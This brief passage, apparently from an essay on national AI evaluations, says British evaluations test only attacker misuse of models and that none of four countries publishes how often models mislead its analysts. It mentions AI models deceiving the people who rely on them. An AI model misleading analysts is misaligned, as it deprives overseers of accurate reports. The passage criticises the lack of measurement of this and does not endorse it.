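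Even the British evaluations measure only what an attacker could do with a model. None of the four countries has published how often models mislead its analysts.
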